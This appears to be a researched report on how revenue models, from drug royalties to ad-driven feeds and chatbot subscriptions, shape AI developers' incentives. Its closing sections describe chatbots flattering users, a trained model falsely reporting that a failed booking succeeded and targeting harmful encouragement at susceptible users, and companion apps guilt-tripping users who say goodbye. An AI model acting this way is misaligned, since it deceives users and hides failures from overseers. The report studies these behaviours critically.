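There is no public record of OpenAI signing a royalty deal. Its best-known drug partnership, with the Danish company Novo Nordisk, covers everything from early research to manufacturing (BioPharm International, 2026). *Novo Nordisk Just Partnered with OpenAI* notes that the companies did not disclose the financial terms, so outsiders can't rule out a royalty. But *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that by September Novo Nordisk had also adopted Claude Science, Anthropic's research software. With two suppliers, the company has little reason to give either a share of its drug revenue and is in a strong position to refuse.

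Companies that deliver molecules can ask for more. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, signed a deal with the drug company Merck on 19 November 2026 to design candidates for a cancer drug. Merck will run and pay for most of what follows, from animal tests to sales. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) sets out what Isomorphic can earn:

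- an undisclosed sum at the start;
- milestone payments, which fall due when the project reaches agreed stages of research, development, approval and sales;
- royalties on net sales, at rates that vary by tier;
- higher royalties if it chooses to help fund development.

Insilico has similar contracts. The drug company Eli Lilly agreed to pay it up to $2.75 billion for drugs not yet tested in humans, but only $115 million, about 4%, was due upfront, according to *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI*. 虎嗅网's *AI公司竞相布局生命科学，但药物研发的赢家可能仍是大型制药企业* (2026) reports an even smaller upfront share in AstraZeneca's deal with the Chinese company CSPC, $110 million out of a possible $5.33 billion, or 2%.

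These headline figures are therefore a poor guide to what AI companies earn. Insilico announced contracts worth up to about $7.3 billion in the first half of 2026, but its revenue was $106 million, mostly from upfront payments. Ren expects milestone payments to become more important as the number of projects grows. Royalties are further away, since even Insilico's most advanced drug, the lung-scarring treatment rentosertib, is unlikely to have Phase 3 results before 2029.

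Anthropic has chosen to own some drug projects outright. In July it bought Mithril Medicine, whose only full-time employee had used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories and take a treatment for a rare muscle disease from an idea to tests in mice. Human trials could start no earlier than the end of 2028, according to 刘 (2026), in *一家"一人药企"被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？*. Unlike a company with only a royalty, an owner pays for failed projects and so has a reason to stop bad ones.

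### Someone else's trial

Suppose an AI developer has helped a drug company find a candidate and will receive 5% of sales. A final trial would cost the drug company $200 million. If regulators approve the drug, it will sell $3 billion worth over its lifetime and make a profit of $1.5 billion before the royalty, which comes to $150 million. All these figures are invented and in today's money. The average results of running the trial would be:

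| Chance of approval | Both companies together | Drug company | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$50 million | −$65 million | +$15 million |
| 14% | +$10 million | −$11 million | +$21 million |
| 20% | +$100 million | +$70 million | +$30 million |

If the chance of success is 10%, the drug company should drop the project. The developer would still gain from continuing, as it would at any chance above zero, because it pays nothing towards the trial. If the developer's model advises the drug company on whether to go ahead, the developer profits from optimistic advice.

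At 14%, the trial is worth running, but the drug company would refuse because the royalty takes too much of its profit. Optimistic advice could correct this mistake, which the royalty caused, but that is a poor defence of optimism because the company could renegotiate the royalty if it had an honest estimate.

The problem is the reverse of the one with lawyers on contingency fees, who do most of the remaining work themselves and so may want to settle too early. The remedy is much the same. Let *p* be the chance of approval, *V* the profit before the royalty, *R* the royalty, *K* the cost of the trial and *c* the developer's share of that cost. The trial is worthwhile for the two companies together if *pV* > *K*. The developer wants it if

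*pR* > *cK*.

The two conditions are the same when *c* = *R*/*V*, which is 10% here. At a 10% chance of approval, a developer that paid a tenth of the cost would lose $5 million on average and would want to stop.

Isomorphic's option to help fund development could have this effect, but the higher royalty that comes with it would work against it. If the developer in the example paid 10% of the cost and its royalty rose from 5% to 8% of sales, it would want to continue whenever the chance of success was above 8.3%, but the trial is worth running only above 13.3%. The public terms don't give the percentages needed to tell how closely Isomorphic's interests match Merck's.

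### Advice that a royalty would favour

A royalty could encourage optimism, and it also makes some answers worth more to the developer than others. Suppose a researcher asks a model how to treat a rare disease, and the evidence equally supports a new molecule and an old drug that costs $50 a year. The old drug has no patent, so it would earn the developer nothing, but patients might be better off with it and could have it years sooner.

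Drug companies already prefer profitable research, so a royalty would mainly remove an AI adviser that didn't share that preference. The same problem affects data. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) points out that some datasets of great public value may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive to pay for them. The OpenAI Foundation, for which Mahajan and Trefethen write, is giving more than $125 million to projects that create or preserve such data. Anthropic also says it will work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. So an AI company's research choices don't depend only on what it can sell, though Anthropic now has shareholders who expect profits.

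A royalty has a mixed effect on honesty about problems. Suppose the model notices that a drug candidate may damage the liver. If chemists can fix this and so raise the chance of approval from 10% to 15%, the developer's expected royalty rises from $15 million to $22.5 million, so it gains from an early warning. If they can't, the warning ends the project and the developer loses its remaining slim chance of a royalty. The drug company and the trial's volunteers, who bear the medical risk, would want both warnings.

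A developer that earns royalties only on drugs its model helped discover would also gain from records that make the model's role look large, while the drug company would gain from making it look small. Patent law complicates this because the United States recognises only human inventors, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. A developer that claimed its model had done all the inventing could endanger the patent its royalty depends on. It would therefore have an incentive to claim a larger contribution under the contract than at the patent office.

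AI companies can have reasons to exaggerate their discoveries even without a royalty. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic said Claude had helped discover an enzyme system with similarities to the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that some scientists called the findings overblown. A reputation for discoveries attracts customers and investors, so a royalty would strengthen an existing motive.

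But a royalty gives the developer a lasting stake in whether the drug works. With token billing, the developer would be paid for a long report on a useless molecule, and with a success fee, it could be paid as soon as the drug company accepted a candidate. The developer earns a royalty only if the drug passes its trials, wins approval and sells, and the royalty stops if a safety problem forces the drug off the market. Few other forms of AI revenue depend on such a demanding test by outsiders. The scientists who receive the advice can also judge it better than a shopper can, and they can test a molecule before they trust the model.

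### What sponsors do to medical research

The closest evidence on how a financial stake affects scientific judgement comes from drug trials. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

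Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the difference. The sponsored studies were at least as good as the others by the usual measures of quality, and better at hiding from patients and doctors who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Sponsors can also get a favourable result from a sound trial by comparing their drug with a low dose of a rival, or by emphasising whichever outcome turned out well.

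In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues looked at trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the sponsor's drug came out ahead. Different companies had sponsored trials of the same pairs of drugs and reached opposite conclusions. A more innocent explanation, that companies pay to test the drugs most likely to work, can't account for these findings.

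Failures also tend to go unreported. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the American drug regulator's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what had appeared in journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive.

Research on cancer drugs suggests that some companies continue projects they should drop. Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. Small companies that had not yet developed a drug were more likely than established ones to move a candidate from the first phase of trials to the second, but their second-phase results were much worse. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to give up their only viable drug. An AI developer with royalties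 on fifty projects would have less reason to keep any one of them going, but unlike those small companies, it wouldn't be paying for the trials.

This evidence is about people and companies, and most of the sponsors owned the product outright. It shows that a financial stake can affect which results people publish and how they describe them, even in a field with regulators and peer review. There is no direct evidence on whether a language model would judge a drug more favourably because the model's maker had a share in the drug. However, some models have been found to treat bad news about their makers more leniently, which is a reason to test for this effect.

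### A reward that arrives too late to train on

A royalty would be almost useless as a direct training reward because it would arrive too late. OpenAI says it takes roughly 10 to 15 years on average to go from identifying a drug's target in the body to American approval. If a developer released a new model every four months, a royalty that arrived after twelve years would reward advice from a model 36 versions old.

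Royalties would also provide a scarce and noisy training signal. A support agent's developer can draw on millions of conversations, while Insilico has only ever produced 33 candidates for preclinical testing. About 90% of drug candidates fail in human trials, often for reasons no one could have predicted from the original advice. When a drug does succeed, thousands of decisions by people and software have contributed, so it would be hard to tell which of the model's answers to reward. No AI-developed drug has yet won approval, so a company that trained a drug-design model only on royalties would have had no training signal so far.

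Early milestones are a more likely source of pressure because they come sooner and more often, and they can also be worth more. Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, has put the current success rate at 8% and development time at twelve years, according to The Decoder. At those figures, a $150 million royalty paid all at once after twelve years would be worth $12 million on average. If money invested elsewhere would grow by 10% a year, that royalty would be worth $3.8 million today, and a $5 million milestone with a 90% chance of being paid in one year would be worth $4.1 million.

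Narasimhan thinks AI could double the success rate to 16% and cut development to seven or eight years. The same royalty, paid in eight years, would be worth $11.2 million today, about three times as much. If AI speeds up drug development as its makers hope, royalties will influence their decisions more.

Milestone payments would affect a model differently depending on what triggers them. A payment for a molecule that binds to its target in an independent laboratory would reward good chemistry, although, as 刘 notes, strong binding is only an early step towards helping a patient. A payment for the drug company's decision to continue would be riskier, because a developer that used such decisions as a training reward could end up with a model that writes persuasive reports about mediocre candidates, much as a support agent could learn to make people give up. No company is known to train a model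 this way.

Revenue could also affect which products a developer builds, without any change to training. OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio in October 2026 for its agents, which monitor studies, track timelines and warn of delays. Any drug company could use such tools, and OpenAI is not known to have bought them because of a royalty. But a developer with royalties in many projects would have more reason to pay for software that keeps them going than for software that recommends which ones to abandon.

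## What did revenue from attention do to social media?

Social media companies can tell within seconds whether a post has held someone's attention, whereas a royalty on a drug may take more than a decade to arrive. Networks such as Facebook, Instagram and Twitter (now X) have earned most of their money from advertising, and people who stay longer see more adverts. If each advert view brought in one cent, a change to the app that led 100 million users to see ten more adverts a day would earn the company an extra $10 million a day.

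The evidence on social media covers many years and concerns software that companies tuned to raise a measured quantity. That makes it more similar to training AI models than the evidence on lawyers or insurance agents is.

### How a feed ranks posts

A chronological feed shows the newest posts first. An engagement-ranked feed sorts posts by how strongly the software expects each user to react to them. For every post it might show, the software uses the person's past behaviour to predict how likely they are to click, how likely they are to reply and how long they will look. It multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

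score = *w*<sub>c</sub> × chance of a click + *w*<sub>r</sub> × chance of a reply + *w*<sub>t</sub> × expected seconds of viewing

The post with the highest score goes to the top of the feed. Real systems use more predictions. In April 2023, Twitter's system used ten, including whether the user would retweet a post or spend at least two minutes on it, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

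The weights can matter as much as the predictions. In this invented example, a click has a weight of 1 and each second of viewing has a weight of 0.01.

| | Friend's hiking photos | Angry post about the town council |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of a reply | 2% | 6% |
| Expected viewing time | 10 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 1 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
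| Score if a reply has a weight of 5 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Raising the weight on replies above 3 puts the angry council post first instead of the hiking photos, even though the posts and the user haven't changed. The formula also counts every reply equally, so an insult adds as many points to the council post as a compliment adds to the photos.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less. The company quickly planned to rebuild its News Feed around a new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), according to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the change in January 2018. He said it would favour personal connections and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

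According to KEYT, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and Facebook used the answers to adjust its weights.

Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or message 30, according to figures later published by *The Wall Street Journal* and quoted in *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*. It then multiplied the points depending on how the people knew each other. A furious comment from a stranger would therefore count for less than one from a friend, but an argument between two friends could score highly.

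Ranking also rewards people for producing more of whatever scores well, and publishers noticed. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in a 2018 email that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching anyone. The Wall Street Journal (2021), which reported the email, points out that BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience and so had an interest in the outcome.

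Facebook's own staff had similar worries. From 2017, Facebook counted emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times as much as a like when ranking posts. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that an employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and abuse. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news.

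Facebook's penalties did not always stop harmful posts from ranking above harmless ones. Facebook cut a harmful post's score by 50% to 90%, but *How Facebook Fills the Feed* notes that scores had no upper limit. A harmful post with 1,000 points would still have 100 after the largest cut, and would rank above a harmless post with 50.

Facebook responded unevenly to these findings. In spring 2020, it stopped boosting posts about politics and health when it predicted that long chains of people would reshare them. Staff proposed doing the same for other subjects, but according to an internal note, Zuckerberg did not want to if it would noticeably reduce MSI. Later that year, the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Merrill and Oremus report that users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before. So, at least by the end of the three years Facebook spent rewarding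 anger, doing so was not measurably increasing engagement.

Canal Meio quotes a Facebook spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the company had tested several versions of the ranking before launch, still aimed to favour posts that inspire interactions between family and friends, and kept refining the formula in response to research and users' feedback. The survey and the later changes support what he said about the aim and the refining. The leaked documents give an incomplete picture, and a link between angry reactions and misinformation doesn't establish how much of either the ranking caused.

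### Do people want what they click on?

An audit of Twitter separated the effect of ranking from people's own choices more cleanly. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. They judged how angry the author was, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

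The table gives each difference as a number of standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in the political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
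| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer. Yet the participants liked its tweets only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, and they liked its political tweets less.

Ranking by what people say they want can reduce how much they see from the other political side. When the researchers re-sorted each participant's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But it became less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side as before. A company, though, could search millions of posts, rather than 20, for civil ones from the other side.

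People can also want a post when they see it and still regret the hour they spent on social media. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, revisit a field experiment they first published in 2021 with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants to use social media less for a few weeks, and these participants kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. Others received a tool for limiting their own future screen time, and many set limits and used their phones less. They could have cut back without the tool, so those who set limits presumably expected to lack self-control.

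From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, meaning time people would rather have spent on something else. The figure comes from an economic model fitted to the experiment, so it depends on the model's assumptions about habits and temptation.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this could mislead even a company that wanted only to make its users happy. In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side that want different things, and the company sees only what the user does.

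An invented example, much simpler than their model, illustrates the idea. A woman opens an app to see a post from her sister, which is worth 10 points to her. Every further post is worth nothing to her and subtracts 1 point for lost time. After each post, there is a fixed chance that she goes on to the next one on impulse.

| Chance that she continues | Average posts per visit | Average value of the visit to her |
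|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 6 points |
| 90% | 10 | 1 point |
| 92% | 12.5 | −1.5 points |

If a company made its feed a little harder to leave, her engagement would double from the first row to the second, while the visit would lose most of its value to her. At 92%, she would be better off never opening the app. If she realised this and deleted it, her engagement would drop from its highest level to zero, as also happens in the full model. Until then, the company might take each increase as proof that she was enjoying herself.

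More engagement can also be good for her. If five relatives had posted, she would have stayed longer and gained more. The company can't tell from a count of posts viewed whether a feed is better or just harder to leave, so it would have to ask her or check whether she still used the app months later.

### Feeds and political attitudes

Some widely feared effects of ranking have been hard to find. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to switch tens of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the apps, but their political attitudes, including their dislike of the other party, hardly changed. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds and found no detectable effect on their opinions.

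This is strong evidence against the idea that a ranked feed quickly radicalises its users. It is less informative about effects that build up over years or across a whole society. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking may change what people write, and someone who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who learned to write for the ranked one. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed in the comparison may have contained less misinformation than usual.

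In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed contained more political posts, so a chronological feed isn't necessarily calmer. In a study published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of hostility directly by using a browser extension to move posts expressing hostility towards political opponents up or down in about 1,250 people's X feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Participants who saw less of this content felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

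An experiment on X by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, published in 2026, may explain why turning ranking off does so little. Users who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one for seven weeks moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, but those who switched the other way did not move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept seeing after the ranking stopped. Neither switch changed how much people disliked the other party.

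Effects on mood also seem modest for most adults. In 2025, a large team that included Allcott and Gentzkow reported that leaving Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, compared with leaving for only one week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04. An average this small could hide serious harm to a minority, and we can learn little about children from these experiments.

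### What the courts found

The lawsuits that reached trial in 2026 centred on children. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent for designing addictive apps and failing to warn of the dangers. CGTN (2026) reports that the jury awarded $4.2 million from Meta and $1.8 million from Google to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

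The most detailed public account of Meta's design choices is a ruling issued on 6 August by New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). An internal presentation from 2020 depicted fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions leading to less time spent. An internal report from 2018 described endless scrolling, autoplay and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". A presentation from 2023 noted that engagement counted especially heavily in ranking posts for teenagers.

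Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could have used the same technology to pursue other goals. For example, it could have asked users more often what they valued, or measured that value over a long period. He found that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments, which would favour features that people enjoy at first but later regret.

Meta compared itself in court to a polluting factory, arguing that a judge may order a factory to stop polluting but not to shut down. The judge accepted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and adverts as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment, on top of $375 million in penalties that a jury had set for misleading the public. Meta said it would appeal, according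 to PBS.

The amount of harm the design caused is less certain than what Meta's staff wrote about it. One of the state's experts estimated that 21% of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. He based the estimate on a survey and adjusted for the other causes it recorded, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Meta's experts testified that scientific studies had not definitively established that social media causes such harm. The judge found their approach too narrow and weighed the studies together with doctors' and teachers' testimony. He also acknowledged that the platforms have benefits and that rivals such as TikTok and Snapchat share the blame.

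Later that month, Meta settled with a coalition of American states without admitting wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms for users under 18, which include a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. The terms also include hidden like counts and the option of a feed without personalised ranking. Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* reports that a judge has since approved the deal.

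One term of Meta's settlement shows how much competition matters. According to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026), Meta will pay about $12 billion over ten years. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar penalties and restrictions, Meta will pay another $5 billion and the daily limit will fall to one hour. A company that reduces engagement when its rivals don't may lose users to them, so even a well-meaning company has a reason to hold back.

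### Harm without intent

Facebook picked quantities that it could count and that were tied to its revenue, such as comments and time spent, and its software then increased them. The ranking score included no term for lost sleep or for a lower opinion of one's neighbours, so the software could leave users angry and teenagers tired without anyone at the company wanting that. Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this neglect of unmeasured goals when they compete with measured ones.

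However, ignorance of the harms explains only the early period. Meta's staff had described some of them by 2018 and 2019, and the company changed some features and kept others. Measuring a harm helps only if someone will accept a worse result on the measure that brings in money. The angry reaction was an easier case because Facebook lost nothing by removing it, though the company found this out only by trying.

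A chatbot could be better than a social media feed at holding attention, if its training rewarded this, because it writes its own answers and can fit each one to the reader. A feed can't show a user anything more flattering or upsetting than what other people have already posted. Writing the answers also makes the chatbot's company more directly responsible for the words, whereas social networks have long argued that American law protects them from liability for what their users post.

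Many chatbots also depend on subscriptions. Unlike advertising, a subscription brings in no extra money when someone uses the chatbot for another hour. But people may renew because the chatbot is useful or because they find it hard to stop using it.

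## Do chatbots flatter and hold on to users because it pays?

Chatbots do flatter people, and several companies have shaped theirs using data on how much people liked or used them. It is less clear whether flattery pays. In one pair of experiments, people trusted a validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but in another experiment, they slightly preferred the less sycophantic of two versions.

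### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these chats last longer. The models are long out of date, but few companies have been so open about training for engagement.

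Chai started with GPT-J, an open model, and trained it further on novels and other literature. It then trained a second, much smaller model on past conversations to predict how a user would react to an answer. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot drafted four answers and showed only the one that the second model rated most likely to engage the user. This selection did not change the chatbot's weights.

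In a thirty-day A/B test, Chai compared three versions of the second model with a chatbot that had none.

| What the second model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that prolonged conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back a month later. People seem to have returned more for answers that satisfied them than for answers that kept them typing. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot became more flattering or whether its users were better off, so their results show only that a company can increase engagement by selecting for it.

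Whether a company wants a user to leave a conversation can depend on how it earns revenue. Chai treated the last answer before a user left as a failure. Under Fin's success fee, a user leaving without replying can count as a resolution, which earns the vendor $0.99.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

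OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already combined several rewards, and the main one had been limiting sycophancy. The company believes that the new reward and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward's influence. Meta's experiment with heart reactions makes this plausible, because even a small weight on users' approval changed a chatbot's behaviour.

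The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' positive response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

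*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later reported that usage had mattered as well as approval. The New York Times article drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure at the company. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version, called HH internally. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and praised users too readily, but the company gave more weight to the metrics.

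If this account is right, OpenAI trained the model partly on ratings and chose it over other candidates partly because people returned to it more often. A company that removed ratings from training could still end up with a flattering chatbot if it kept choosing whichever version people returned to most.

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have fallen ill anyway, so these cases can't show how many crises the chatbot caused.

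In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality.

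OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Chai's results suggest that return visits are a better measure than conversation length. But counting return visits doesn't distinguish people who come back for praise from those who come back for working code.

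### Flattery for the few who reward it

Average ratings can also hide differences in how a chatbot treats different users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeated the process several times, collecting new ratings and training the model on them each time.

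At first, the model almost always behaved well. It then learned to encourage drug use or theft when simulated users wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political opinions. When a booking tool failed, it learned to report that the booking had gone through, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. As in the *Moloch's Bargain* simulations, nobody had told the model to deceive anyone.

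In another test, the researchers had only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from clues about their character and to give such encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

| Share of answers that get a thumbs-up | Honest with everyone | Validates everyone | Validates only the susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
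| From the susceptible 2% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| From the other 98% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| From all users | 59.2% | 11.4% | 60.4% |

The targeted policy scores highest, but by just 1.2 percentage points. A company that looked only at the average would see a slight improvement and no sign of the harm.

The researchers' remedies were only partly effective. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when these made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking test, this stopped the model from lying, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

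Williams and colleagues used simulated users instead of real people, and wrote them to reward bad behaviour. They accept that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how many real users would approve of being misled, but it does show that even a very small number could be enough to teach a model to mislead those users.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

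Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship, romance or emotional support. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps, exchange four rounds of messages and then say goodbye. The companions responded to 37% of 1,200 goodbyes with one of six emotional tactics, such as trying to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or hinting that there was more to say.

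People often close an app without saying goodbye, so these tactics would appear in a smaller share of conversations than of farewells. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell. If a fifth of conversations on a companion app included one, and the app responded manipulatively to 37% of those farewells, about 7% of conversations would involve manipulation. The share would be higher among the most engaged users, who said goodbye more often.

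In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies from a companion chatbot increased users' activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. That may still be only a short delay, since people normally write little after saying goodbye. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics could also lose a company customers, because they made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive.

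These apps earn money from subscriptions, adverts and in-app purchases, and De Freitas and colleagues argue that all three give companies a reason to prolong use. But the audit can't show why the companions replied as they did. Companies may have trained or instructed them to keep users from leaving. Or the companions may have been imitating clingy characters from fiction, or playing a role that another user had written, since Character.ai lets users create characters.

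### Do people prefer a chatbot that takes their side?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence that chatbots flatter users. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged that the writer of every post behaved badly, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

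They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read an AI answer that either supported or criticised them. In the other, people exchanged eight rounds of messages with a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives. The table compares participants who got the validating AI with those who got the critical one.

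| Participants' ratings | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for such questions | +13% | +13% |

People also trusted the validating AI 6% to 9% more. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because it makes people want to come back.

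A newer experiment casts doubt on that conclusion. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as sharing money with a stranger, choosing an investment or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. One version of the chatbot had instructions that imitated ChatGPT's usual style, and the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

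If flattery pushes people further the way they already lean, people who lean opposite ways should end up further apart. The researchers measured this gap in standard deviations.

| | Share of the chatbot's points that supported the user's leaning | Gap between people with opposite leanings |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary version | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic version | 77% | 1.00 |

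The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, but it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for a prediction, and 82% expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic version left the gap almost unchanged.

The likely reason is that a biased adviser can still be informative. More than a third of the ordinary chatbot's points went against the user's leaning, and it also supplied facts. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. People may also have learned to discount a chatbot's praise, which would explain why frequent users of AI moved closer together than others did. For tasks without a correct answer, a smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, because two people who care differently about generosity have no reason to give a stranger the same amount.

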